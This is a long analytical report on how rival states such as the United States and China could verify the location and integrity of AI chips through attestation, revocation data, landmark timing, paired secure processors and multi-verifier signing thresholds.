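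An audit would document the withdrawal but would not restore the service. If the code were published, China could run its own copy of the verifier, but the copy would need fresh reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA, as Trust Outpost does. An operator in a neutral country might resist American pressure for longer, but if it needed a certificate from BIS, BIS could revoke the certificate.

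Months of location pings to a whole fleet of chips would reveal more than a single ping does. Supporters of location checks answer the fear of spying by saying that a ping reveals little. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, as saying that it would show nothing about what a customer was doing with a chip, "not even where exactly the chip is". That is a fair description of one ping, but if 20,000 chips in one region began responding in the same week, anyone reading the records would learn roughly when a large computing cluster had started up and how big it was.

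A Chinese official would also notice that NVIDIA, which holds the location records, plans to work with the intelligence and national security community. In the same announcement that made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds, NVIDIA introduced a vice president for global intelligence, who will lead a team with government experience to do this work. The announcement does not link the team to the location records, but that would not be enough to reassure China.

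None of the three remedies would solve this problem. Published code can show what the software collects, and an auditor can check who has authorised access, but neither can rule out a copy made secretly under a government order. A third party under American jurisdiction could receive the same order as NVIDIA. China would be safer if the operator collected less or never held the full records.

### A single operator and one side's chips

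Even an honest operator could suffer a break-in. An attacker who stole its signing key could issue passes for chips that had never answered a challenge, and one who reached its database could read the whole register. A single site is easier to guard than a dozen but a more valuable target, and no second operator would hold results that might reveal the tampering. Audits and published code would reduce the risk by helping outsiders find weaknesses. If a certified third party ran the verifier instead, attackers would target that party.

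The remaining problem is which chips the system covers. Since the US bill does not require checks on chips inside the United States, China would disclose information about the American-made chips it holds and learn nothing about America's own. NVIDIA's verifier would not check Huawei's chips either. A better operator, a stricter audit or open code could not change that, because someone with authority over America's own chips would have to agree to put them under the same checks.

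Chinese analysts have objected to this imbalance. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) finds a "largely one-way transparency requirement" in a draft BIS rule that the administration withdrew in March. The rule would have required buyers of medium-sized computing clusters to disclose their business models and customers, among other things. The paper adds that if location checks became a condition of buying even small numbers of chips, research institutions in Europe and Asia could fall within the "traceable reach of the U.S. regulatory system".

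### China and the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator told NVIDIA to explain the security risks and submit proof, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The report also mentions American lawmakers' calls for "tracking and positioning" functions in exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill in May that would require location verification, according to Daily Sabah's report on the summons.

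The summons and the bill are documented, but the claim that the H20 contained a back door is an allegation. In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "already mature". Even if they were, NVIDIA might not have put them in the H20.

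NVIDIA denied the allegation, saying in a statement quoted by DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* describes a blog post in which David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, also denied that the chips had a kill switch. Reber cited as a warning the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal to build official access into encrypted communications.

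The regulator's claim about tracking had more support than its claim about remote shutdown. AI Frontiers reported in May 2025 that NVIDIA had acknowledged it could feasibly build a system to transmit limited data, including location. NVIDIA later built location software, but customers install it and it cannot switch a chip off, so it is not evidence of a hidden function in the H20.

The regulator's two complaints correspond to intelligence collection and withdrawal of service. Its demand for proof resembled a call for an outside audit, which would have been difficult because failing to find a back door does not prove that there isn't one. Published code has a similar weakness unless the buyer can confirm that the chip runs only that code.

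### The reported shipment trackers

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch diversions to China. According to *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025), the shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers with NVIDIA and AMD chips. The trackers were usually in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers, and some were as large as smartphones. They were reportedly meant to help investigators build cases against people suspected of breaking export controls.

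The report relies on anonymous sources, who said that BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI might be involved. All three agencies declined to comment. heise's *US authorities allegedly secretly build location trackers into AI servers* adds that nobody outside the operation knows which authority installs the trackers, where in the supply chain this happens or when it began, although known cases go back to at least 2024. Resellers in Asia reportedly remove the trackers before sending the hardware on.

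heise suggests that China's suspicions may have had some basis after all. The report supports only part of them. Someone added these trackers to particular shipments, so they say nothing about what NVIDIA builds into its chips, and the reported targets were servers that the United States did not allow into China, whereas it had just cleared the H20 for sale there. If the report is accurate, though, American agencies have already collected location data covertly. China could then reasonably suspect that a declared verifier would operate alongside undeclared tracking. Auditing the verifier would not settle that suspicion, since the auditor would be examining only the declared system.

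### What China has done since

Most of the reported measures have pushed Chinese buyers away from American chips. In September 2025 the same regulator reportedly told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders (Engadget, *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips*). That November, Reuters reported that China had ordered state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or drop plans to buy them, according to Goreja's *China bans foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres amid US tensions*. The sources were anonymous and could not say whether the order applied nationwide (The Jakarta Post, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say*, 2025).

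These orders are poor evidence of how much China fears tracking, because China also wants to build up its own chipmakers, which would be reason enough to turn buyers away from NVIDIA. The first "secure and reliable" list of AI chips, which Chinese evaluators released in May 2026, is poor evidence for the same reason. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* (Li, 2026) lists nine chips from seven makers, including those two companies. DigiTimes reports that the certification lasts three years and that the wider evaluation system increasingly guides procurement. The list is for domestic chips, so NVIDIA's absence does not mean that its products failed a security test.

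*China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States enforced new curbs on remote access to AI chips. That dispute is about who may use chips remotely, not about who checks where they are.

China's new technical rules bear more directly on verification. In January 2026 a national standards committee adopted a guide to security functions for AI chips, with basic and enhanced requirements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026). An industry standard on the same seven areas of security took effect in May. *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025), from the Cybersecurity Association of China (CSAC), forbids interfaces that bypass a chip's protections to reach its internal storage, which would exclude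 one kind of back door. But it has no clause on location tracking or remote shutdown, the two functions the regulator had complained about.

It also requires every chip to have a unique identifier and recommends an identity certificate based on a protected hardware component. An evaluator tests the certificate by asking the chip for its certificate chain and checking that the chain is valid, much as a verifier does at the start of attestation. Huawei, Alibaba and several Chinese chip designers helped draft the standard. If they follow the recommendation, their chips will meet one of the main requirements for attestation. But an American verifier could not authenticate the chips until it had the Chinese manufacturers' public root keys and a reason to trust them.

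## What must be shared before a second verifier is independent?

China could avoid relying on an American verifier by running its own, but how much that helped would depend on what its verifier checked the chips against. Suppose that, under the same imagined agreement to limit AI chips, China's verifier could challenge every chip in a declared American data centre. Both sides know the factory made 10,000 chips. The Chinese verifier sends 10,000 fresh nonces and gets back 10,000 valid signatures. Every certificate chain leads to the manufacturer's root key and every measurement is on the approved list, so all the chips pass.

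The verifier has made no mistake, but the manufacturer, working with the US government, has approved altered firmware that hides part of what the chips do. It has also sent 2,000 of the chips to a secret site and issued their certificates to keys held in ordinary software on servers in the declared data centre. That software answers every challenge in place of the missing chips, and it passes a location check because the servers are in the right building.

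Running its own server protects China from an operator who lies about verdicts, but not from a manufacturer who lies about chips, because the manufacturer supplies everything the server compares the evidence with.

### How Intel let others run verifiers

Intel has already had to decide how much of this to share for its own processors. Its Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a processor run software in a protected enclave and attest to what is running there. At first, customers sent the evidence to a free Intel service, which evaluated it. Large companies kept asking to build their own verifiers, according to Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018). Intel's *Orientation Guide* gives some of their reasons: parts of their networks could not reach the internet, they did not want to outsource decisions about trust, and some distributed systems worked better without a single point of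 verification. A government would probably object for the same reasons.

In December 2018 Intel released components for outside verifiers, but they worked only on processors with a new hardware feature, Flexible Launch Control. This feature lets the machine's owner, instead of Intel, decide which enclaves may start, including those that can read the identifier needed to fetch the chip's certificate. At first Intel supported the components only on servers with Xeon E processors, and some of those servers needed an update to their start-up firmware.

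Older processors without the feature had to stay with Intel's own service. From the third generation of Xeon Scalable server processors onward, Intel supported only the new scheme, mainly because data-centre customers wanted more control and less reliance on Intel's infrastructure. Intel closed the old service on 2 April 2025. Many of the products that had used it were already out of support, but any still in use that could produce only the old kind of evidence lost their verifier.

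Under the new scheme, the customer judges the evidence, but Intel still supplies the data needed to do so. An outside verifier needs a certificate for the chip's key, the revocation lists, data on which security patches count as current, and the identity of the enclave that signs the evidence. Intel signs and publishes all four. Intel's self-signed root certificate, at the top of the hierarchy, is valid until the end of 2049 (Intel, 2020). The certificates for individual chips last about seven years.

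A customer can store all this data locally and check evidence without contacting Intel each time, until something expires. In 2025 Kimura, from the company Datachain, asked on Intel's support forum whether Intel would replace a certificate used to verify the patch data, which was due to expire on 21 May. Datachain's verifier accepted only unexpired data. Intel issued a new certificate, and Kimura confirmed that it had arrived. This was a routine support request for a customer, but a rival state running its own verifier would have had to make the same request. If Intel had refused, the state would have had to stop passing chips or start accepting expired data.

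### The root key and the chips' own keys

The Trusted Computing Group lists three pillars of attestation, one of which is the vendor's endorsement of each device's identity before the device ships. The 2,000 invented chips exploit that endorsement. A verifier cannot tell whether a certified key is inside a chip or in a file, because its only evidence either way is the manufacturer's signature.

A manufacturer that keeps copies of its chips' secrets could impersonate a chip without misusing certificates. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, part of the documentation for privacy software, explains that each SGX processor derives its signing key from a secret that Intel also knows. Intel keeps these secrets to support attestation, and there is no sign that it has misused them. But anyone who knew a processor's secret could calculate its signing key and sign attestations as that processor.

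A rival's verifier might detect a copied key if two machines used it at the same time from places too far apart for one chip to have answered from both. This check would not catch the invented chips, because only one machine uses each of their keys.

Witnessed key generation would catch them. Each chip would generate its key internally while representatives of both states watched, counted the chips and recorded the public half of every key. China's verifier would then reject the 2,000 software keys because they were not on the list, and it would find no responses signed with 2,000 of the keys that were. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes much of the necessary access for factories that make a special security processor, including continuous camera coverage and, for example, one person from each major bloc on site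 at all times. Those people would also have to record the keys. Recording them would help only if each chip generated its own key and the manufacturer kept no copy, which rules out Intel's SGX arrangement.

Inspectors who missed the manufacturing stage could still visit the data centre, pick 20 of the 10,000 registered chips at random, and ask to see each one sign a nonce while connected to the inspectors' own equipment. If a fifth of the registered chips were invented, the inspectors would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of finding at least one. If only 20 were invented, the chance would fall to about 4%.

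### Reference values and firmware review

The altered firmware passes because the manufacturer put its hash on the approved list. NVIDIA publishes its list, and an IETF wiki page shows how anyone can query it for reference values covering GPU drivers, start-up firmware, network cards and switches. The entry for one network card, the ConnectX-7, holds five measurements, four of which are bare hashes. The certificate behind NVIDIA's signature on the entry is valid from 2025 to the end of 2039.

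Publication makes some kinds of cheating harder. A Chinese verifier could store every entry and compare its copies with other countries', which would reveal whether NVIDIA had given verifiers different values or secretly changed an old entry. But this comparison would not detect the altered firmware in the example, because the manufacturer gives everyone the same hash for it.

To catch the alteration, Chinese reviewers would need to read the source code and have a way to build it that produced exactly the published hash. Without that build, they might review one program while the chips loaded another. The two states could then both sign each approved reference value, and China's verifier would reject any firmware without the Chinese signature. NVIDIA would have to show a rival's engineers code that it treats as proprietary, and it might refuse.

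*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes moving the sensitive functions to a separate processor to avoid this problem. The processor would run open-source firmware that the chip's owner could compile, and it would accept an update only if a required number of named parties had signed it.

Even if the manufacturer cooperates with joint approval, reviewers may overlook a well-hidden back door, and a state can delay an urgent security patch by withholding its signature. Joint approval also would not catch the invented chips, because software that holds a certified key can report any hash, including a jointly approved one. Witnessed key generation would catch the invented chips but not the altered firmware, because a real chip with a properly recorded key will load that firmware and report its approved hash. China would therefore need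 both remedies to catch both frauds.

### Revocation lists

Control over revocation lets a manufacturer make good chips fail or bad ones pass. Under political pressure, it could revoke the certificates of chips in Chinese data centres. If it learned that someone had extracted keys from American chips, it could also leave those keys off the revocation list, so that forged replies continued to pass.

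China could deal with the first abuse by keeping its own copy, or mirror, of the lists. Each of Intel's revocation lists has a number, an issue date and a date for the next update, so a verifier that stored them all could tell when one was missing or late. Countries could also compare their mirrors to see whether they had received different lists. A mirror is better for privacy too, because downloading a whole list doesn't reveal which chip the verifier is checking. If China thought a revocation was political, its verifier could ignore it.

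Mirroring doesn't help with stolen keys that the manufacturer never reported, since the copy would omit them too. China could add compromised keys to its copy, but only those it had discovered itself. Mirroring wouldn't catch either fraud in the opening example, because the manufacturer has no reason to revoke certificates that it is using to cheat.

Patch data gives the manufacturer the same power in a subtler form. A verifier for SGX uses Intel's data to decide whether a machine is up to date, out of date, or up to date but poorly configured. Intel could make a whole generation of machines fail under a strict rule by changing which patches it counts as current, without revoking any keys.

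### Access to the evidence

A verifier also needs the chip to respond to its requests. The older SGX processors show that the manufacturer can decide whether it will when designing the hardware, years before anyone asks for a second verifier. A dishonest manufacturer could design chips whose evidence only its own service could check, and then give China the results. China would notice if it received no results, but not if the service left out failed checks.

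The manufacturer could also write firmware that recognised Chinese challenges, perhaps by their network address, and falsely reported that nothing was wrong. Reviewing the firmware is the most direct way to find such code. An agreement would also have to give each state the right to send its own nonces and receive the signed evidence itself, in a documented format. Intel's current scheme partly meets this requirement, because customers can build verifiers on their own premises with open-source code.

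### What an inspector can learn from a finished chip

Firmware review relies on the chip measuring its firmware accurately. If the manufacturer has altered the permanent code that takes the first measurements, or the circuits around it, the chip can report an approved hash while running something else. No verifier could detect this from the evidence, so someone would have to examine the hardware.

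Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, including detailed physical imaging to check that each chip matches its design. If each device has a probability *p* of selection and the batch contains *n* compromised devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1,000 devices are compromised and inspectors sample one in every 1,000 devices, the chance of sampling at least one compromised device is 63%. If only 100 are compromised, the chance is about 10%. Aarne and Petrie add that inspectors could save money by fully imaging only some of the sampled chips. If they imaged one in ten, the chance of imaging at least one of the 1,000 compromised devices would also fall to about 10%. Inspectors who imaged one would still have to recognise the alteration.

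Advanced AI chips are harder to inspect. They contain tens of billions of transistors, and imaging the lower layers usually means stripping away the upper ones, so a laboratory can examine a sample but cannot clear the chip that goes into service. Inspectors would also need to compare the sample with the full design, which is among the manufacturer's most valuable secrets. Aarne and Petrie intend their detailed production checks mainly for a dedicated security processor, whose design the participating states would already have agreed on.

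Even if a chip matches its design perfectly, the design itself might contain a deliberate weakness. As precedents, Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think such flaws could be even harder to find in a chip's physical defences, because the methods for proving those correct are less established. They suggest that states that distrust each other design the components together, with each side having to justify every choice. They expect existing commercial designs to fall short anyway, because chip companies hurry products to market and protect them against attackers weaker than a state.

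Harack describes an approach that relies less on the AI chips. States would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres. They would also build a separate data centre, which each side would check, and use it to run the verification computations without exposing secrets. Harack thinks rules about data-centre computation cannot be verified today but expects five years of serious effort to change that.

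### Paired processors made by rival blocs

If two countries cannot agree on a common design, the proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, offers a way for each to build its own part of the system. In the basic version that Petrie and colleagues describe, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a secure processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the secure processor, which can read, block or encrypt it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secrets and permanently disables the chip.

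Aarne and Petrie consider using two such processors, one designed and manufactured by each bloc. Both would follow the same specification, everything would pass through both, and in one version the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one processor would achieve little, because the other bloc's processor would not have the same back door. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they believed the blocs were not colluding.

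Pairing could also solve the root key problem, although Aarne and Petrie don't specify how the integration would work. If each processor signed the evidence with a key that traced back to its own bloc's root key, neither bloc could produce valid evidence for a nonexistent chip without the other's help.

Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost would be tolerable as long as the security hardware is cheap compared with the AI chip. For example, they say that an increase in overhead from 5% to 10% would not make the proposal unworkable. The engineering difficulties look more serious than the cost, because the component that compares the two outputs must sit in an enclosure that both blocs trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc.

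The matching rule could also let either bloc shut down the other's chips. A bloc could hide a trigger that makes its own processor give a wrong answer, so that the two outputs differ and the device locks. A second verifier should prevent this kind of withdrawal of service. A milder response to a mismatch, such as an alert, would reduce the risk but would also let a cheating device keep running.

Aarne and Petrie's other option is adversarial design, in which each bloc makes the enclosures for the other's chips. The United States would want the enclosures around Chinese chips to be hard to open, and China would want the same for American chips. Aarne and Petrie do not recommend this for the secure processor, because the bloc that made it could plant a flaw that restricted the other's chips.

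No one has built a FlexHEG device that is secure enough for a treaty. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues described work on a demonstration unit made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000. They did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. They expected the research to take several years and were unsure how secure the result would be.

### Who can check Huawei's chips?

Reciprocal checks would require Chinese accelerators to attest too, and Huawei's already have the main components. According to Huawei (2025), its Ascend chips contain a hardware root of trust, check their firmware at start-up and support remote attestation. The protected environment on the chip produces a report of its identity and security status. Huawei also says that several pieces of the start-up and security firmware are certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security.

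Outsiders can also run a verifier for these chips. The openEuler software project's *AGENTS.md* describes Global Trust Authority, the project's open-source attestation service, which carries Huawei's copyright. The service checks evidence from Ascend chips and other hardware, and validates the chain of trust behind the key that signed the evidence. Its Ascend support was still changing in mid-2026, when a change list on GitCode, which hosts the code, recorded improvements to how the software generates policies for those chips.

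An American agency could therefore install the software and judge Ascend evidence on its own server, but it would depend on Huawei much as a Chinese verifier depends on NVIDIA. *GuardAIn*, a research prototype that Dhar, Thorens and colleagues built by modifying the firmware of an Ascend 910A, shows how much the manufacturer controls. The manufacturer programs a secret key into the chip during production, and the chip accepts only firmware signed with the manufacturer's root key.

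The two countries would thus be asking each other for similar concessions, which could make a bargain easier. Global Trust Authority accepts new types of hardware through plug-ins, so a state with the necessary data from both manufacturers could in principle add NVIDIA's GPUs and check both countries' chips on one server.

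## How would verifiers run by rival states work together?

If the United States and China struck that bargain, each could judge the other's chips with keys and reference values it had good reason to trust, but they would still have to decide what their verifiers should exchange. They could share the chips' signed replies and judge them separately, share only their results, or sign one result together. Nobody appears to have built such a network for AI chips, and no published proposal seems to describe a complete one, so the designs below combine parts from several sources.

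### Three layouts

In the simplest layout, each state checks the evidence itself. For example, a chip in Texas sends its signed reply to both an American verifier and a Chinese one. Each verifier applies its own rules without relying on the other's result.

Alternatively, each state could check the chips on its own territory and send signed results to an international body. The body would learn, for example, that the American verifier had passed 10,000 chips, but it would not see the attestations those chips had signed.

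In a joint network, several verifiers would judge the same evidence and issue a single result, which would count only if enough of them signed it.

Harack distinguishes direct verification, in which a state or an international institution examines another state's conduct itself, from indirect verification, in which an intermediary such as a domestic regulator examines it. Sending national results to an international body is indirect, while the other two layouts are direct. Harack expects inspecting parties to prefer direct verification because it gives them more reliable information. Inspected parties are likely to prefer indirect verification because it lets them keep their most valuable secrets behind an intermediary.

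Indirect verification has precedents in civil aviation, shipping and finance, where international organisations judge whether states have put agreed standards into their own laws. But an American verifier reporting on American data centres could lie about the results, so the international body would need the right to demand the original replies. If the American verifier had falsely passed 50 of 10,000 chips, and the body asked for the replies from 100 chips chosen at random, it would have about a 40% chance of picking at least one of the 50, or about 92% if it asked for 500. The body would also need its own verifier, with its own keys and reference values, to judge those replies.

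Harack takes no position on whether an international institution is desirable, but says institutions are particularly valuable when three or more states have to follow a complicated protocol. Two states could manage without one.

### The IETF's work on multiple verifiers

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is working on attestation with several verifiers, but mainly for servers with processors, GPUs and other parts from different suppliers, rather than for verifiers run by rival states. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that one verifier may not know how to judge all the parts, and that a supplier may not want to give its reference values to someone else's verifier. The draft is a work in progress, and its 5 May 2026 version was due to expire on 6 November unless a newer one replaced it.

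The draft describes two basic patterns and a hybrid of them. In the hierarchical pattern, a lead verifier splits the evidence among specialised verifiers and combines their answers. Intel's cloud service already does something similar when it forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA and copies NVIDIA's result into its own. In the cascaded pattern, all the evidence passes along a chain of verifiers. Each checks the part it can assess and adds its finding, and the last one assembles the overall result.

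Neither pattern has rivals check one another's work. In the hierarchical pattern, the lead verifier and the specialists fully trust each other, and each specialist is the only judge of its part. In a message to the working group's mailing list, Fontaine (2026) objected that the final decision's quality "collapses rapidly" as independent verifiers are added, because one compromised verifier can be enough to spoil it. Another participant, Muhammad Usama Sardar, opposed adopting the draft, partly because he thought it implicitly promoted blind trust in vendors, but the working group adopted it.

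Fontaine's objection holds when verifiers divide up the evidence, but not when they all judge the same evidence. Suppose each of five verifiers has a 95% chance of being honest, independently of the others. If each judges a different part, all five must be honest, and the chance of that is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If all five judge everything and a result needs three signatures, at least three must be honest, and the chance of that is about 99.9%. Governments do not become dishonest independently of one another, so the real benefit would be smaller.

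Fontaine's remedy is to have a shared verifier check the others. Rival states would still face the original problem of deciding who runs the shared verifier.

An earlier draft, *Handling Multiple Verifiers in the RATS Architecture* (Zhang, Labiod and colleagues, 2024), came closer to what rival states would need. It allowed for a verifier that behaves inconsistently and proposed combining results from several verifiers. (RATS is the IETF's abbreviation for remote attestation procedures.) The draft expired in April 2025.

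### One joint check, step by step

With an ordinary nonce, only the verifier that sent it knows directly that it was new. If five states want to check a chip together, they can all get that assurance through a standard cryptographic technique called commit and reveal:

1. Each verifier picks a long random number and publishes the number's hash. This commits the verifier to the number without revealing it.
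2. When all five hashes are public, each verifier publishes its number, and the others check that it matches the hash.
3. Everyone hashes the five numbers together. The result is the nonce.
4. The chip signs its measurements together with the nonce, and its host sends the signed reply to all five verifiers.
5. Each verifier judges the reply separately and signs a result, which includes a hash of the reply it judged.

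One honest contributor is enough to guarantee that the nonce is fresh. Even if the other four agreed on their numbers a week earlier, they could not have predicted the combined hash without the fifth number, so nobody could have recorded the chip's reply in advance.

The commitments matter most if the same hash also decides which chips to test. Without them, the last verifier to publish could see the other four numbers, try millions of its own and choose one that steered the test away from chips its government had moved. Even with commitments, the last verifier to reveal its number can work out the nonce before the others and refuse to publish if it dislikes the outcome. The others should treat repeated refusals as suspicious, because a state that can abandon rounds freely can keep trying until it gets a sample it likes.

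If the host sends the reply to only some of the verifiers, they can forward it to the rest, who can check the chip's signature themselves. If the chip signed two different replies to the same nonce, the verifiers would find out because the hashes in their results would differ. A joint challenge also prevents firmware from identifying a challenge as China's and answering it differently, although the firmware could still give every verifier the same false answer.

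If the verifiers disagree about a reply, either they are using different reference values, revocation data, rules or software, or one of them is lying. *TrustMee* (2026), a design for a verifier that can handle many kinds of hardware, would make it easier to rule out software as the cause. It runs the evidence-checking code in an isolated sandbox and includes the code's hash in the signed result. A dishonest verifier could report a false hash, but anyone with the same evidence, code and supporting data could repeat the check.

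The joint nonce alone is not safe for location checks, because all five verifiers know it before any landmark server sends it. If one of them belongs to the state whose chip is being tested, that state could have a chip at a secret site sign the nonce early, then copy the signed reply to a machine next to the landmark. When the landmark started its clock, the machine would answer almost immediately. To prevent this, each landmark would have to add its own random number when it started timing, and the chip would have to sign both numbers.

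### Signatures can be rechecked, but timings cannot

Anyone with the right public key can check a chip's signature a year later and get the same result as the verifier that first received it. But a delay happens only once, and the landmark's statement is the only record of it. The landmark can sign the statement, but the signature shows only which landmark made it, not whether it is true.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that an adversary who controls a landmark can falsify its timings directly, without manipulating the network. Such a landmark can report any number, whereas an honest landmark's reading can only err by being too long. An American landmark could therefore make a chip at a secret site appear to be in its declared data centre, or make a Chinese chip that hasn't moved look as if it might have.

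An undated design memo that builds on the IAPS paper suggests reducing this dependence on the landmark by running landmarks in secure enclaves that attest to their own software. This would show that a landmark was running the right timing program. But the landmark's owner could still move it to another city without reporting the move, and might be able to interfere with its clock.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how the chip could do the timing. The chip would contact the landmark, perhaps without identifying itself, and measure how long the answer took. It could then sign a limited claim, for example that it is in an allowed area, without revealing its location to the landmark. Both states would have to trust the chip's clock and firmware instead of the landmark's. A dishonest landmark operator could also give the landmark's key to a machine beside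 the chip, and that machine's fast answers would make the chip seem close to the landmark.

*5G CATS* (2026) uses mobile phone networks, with the base station as the landmark. An attacker could imitate a base station with a radio, so the chip includes the identity of its cell in each reply. The verifier compares this with the phone company's connection records and the base station's timing measurements. This makes outside attacks harder, but a Chinese verifier would still rely on an American phone company for the records of a chip in Texas.

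Rival states could also each put a landmark in the same building in a neutral country. Their readings for a chip should be nearly the same, so a large difference would show that at least one was wrong, though not which. If the dispute continued, inspectors could visit the chip's data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that states could start physical inspections immediately, with inspectors counting chips and installing cameras. But the inspected state would have to let inspectors into its data centres, which remote location checks are meant to avoid.

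### Locating a chip when some landmarks lie

Network researchers have tried to design systems that work even if some landmarks are dishonest. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) presents one for blockchains, whose participants sometimes earn rewards for being in particular places and so have a reason to lie about their location. The memo based on the IAPS paper recommends this method for AI chips, with landmarks signing their distance estimates and sharing them with each other.

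In this method, a machine claims to be at a certain place, and every landmark within 2,000 km of that place pings it. Each landmark sends 20 packets, keeps the shortest round-trip time and converts it into a greatest possible distance, using a curve calibrated on real internet traffic. The system then works out how far the machine could be from its claimed place in each compass direction without contradicting that landmark. The limit is:

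R = √(d² − c² sin² α) − c cos α

Here *d* is the greatest possible distance between the landmark and the machine, *c* is the distance from the landmark to the claimed place, and *α* is the angle between the chosen direction and the line from the landmark to the claimed place. Suppose a landmark is 300 km from the claimed place and its reading puts the machine at most 500 km from the landmark. The machine could then be up to 200 km from the claimed place in the direction away from the landmark, or up to 800 km in the opposite direction.

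If every landmark is honest, the system can use the smallest limit in each direction. If some may be dishonest, it discards the smallest limits, one for each landmark that may be dishonest, and uses the next one. Suppose five landmarks give limits of 80, 120, 600, 700 and 900 km in one direction, and up to two may be dishonest. The system discards the 80 and the 120 and uses 600 km. At least one of the three smallest limits must have come from an honest landmark, so the machine cannot be more than 600 km away in that direction. But if all five landmarks were honest, the system has replaced a correct limit of 80 km with a much looser one.

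Sheng and colleagues define the uncertainty as the largest of these limits over all directions. They prove that the machine cannot be farther than this from its claimed place, as long as there are no more liars than the system allows, nobody can forge signatures, and honest landmarks never underestimate the greatest possible distance.

They tested the method on 450 machines in the United States. The tests used ordinary pings, not signed replies from AI chips. The share of honest machines with an uncertainty below each limit rose with the number of landmarks:

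| Landmarks | Uncertainty below 100 km | Uncertainty below 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | about 20% | about 80% |
| 37 | about 25% | about 85% |
| 450 | about 45% | about 95% |

The researchers also tested false claims that 206 machines in Canada, Mexico, Cuba and Puerto Rico were on the US mainland. Rejecting every claim with an uncertainty above 1,000 km caught all the false ones, but it also rejected 5% of true claims with 450 landmarks and 15% with 37. Raising the cut-off to 1,500 km reduced the share of true claims rejected to 2% with 450 landmarks, but one in ten false claims was then accepted.

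Those results assume honest landmarks. Accuracy fell as the researchers allowed for more dishonest ones, and they conclude that the system can withstand up to 2% dishonest landmarks (nine out of 450) with a 12% error rate. They suggest that it might tolerate up to 10% if it ignored a 60-degree range of directions around the one with the greatest uncertainty. That might be acceptable for a blockchain, but a state could exploit this by hiding chips in the ignored direction.

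Several of the method's assumptions also fit rival states poorly. Sheng and colleagues assume that dishonest landmarks are scattered at random. A state's landmarks would more likely be clustered on its own territory, so most of the landmarks within 2,000 km of a chip in Texas might be American. If the chip were American too, China would have to assume that all the American landmarks could be dishonest.

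The calibration curve is another weakness, because a state could defeat it with dark fibre. Using the speed of light in fibre instead avoids this problem but gives looser limits. With 450 landmarks, only about 67% of the honest machines had an uncertainty below 1,000 km using the speed of light in fibre, compared with 95% using the calibrated curve.

If the United States and China each ran half of the landmarks, China would do at least as well by ignoring the American half and using the smallest limit from its own. But its landmarks would have to be close to American data centres. American authorities might interfere with servers it rented in the United States, and landmarks in Canada or Mexico would be farther away and give looser limits. In tests by Alpay and Alpay, the best radius was 79 km, but it grew to 298 km for a GPU whose nearest honest landmark was farther away.

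### How many signatures should a joint result need?

Voting works better for signed evidence than for timings. Honest verifiers who apply the same rules to the same data should agree, but landmarks in different places will measure different delays even if they are all honest. In such a vote, *n* verifiers judge a reply, up to *f* of them may be dishonest, and a joint result needs *k* signatures.

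The dishonest verifiers could all sign a false pass. To stop them from approving it alone, *k* must be greater than *f*. They could also all refuse to sign a true result, leaving only *n* − *f* honest signatures. To stop them from blocking it, *k* must be no greater than *n* − *f*. Together, these conditions give:

f < k ≤ n − f

If up to two of five verifiers may be dishonest, *k*, the number that must approve a result, has to be 3. It must be more than 2 so that two dishonest verifiers cannot approve a false result on their own, and at most 3 so that the three honest ones can approve a true result without them.

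With two verifiers, one of which may be dishonest, no value of *k*, the number of signatures required, prevents both false passes and blocked results. Requiring one signature lets either state falsely pass its own chips, while requiring both lets either state block any result.

| Verifiers (*n*) | Possible liars (*f*) | Signatures needed (*k*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | No number works |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
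| 4 | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 3, 4 or 5 |

A larger network can also keep working when some honest verifiers are offline. With seven verifiers, two of which might lie, and a threshold of three, two of the five honest verifiers could be offline and the other three could still issue a result.

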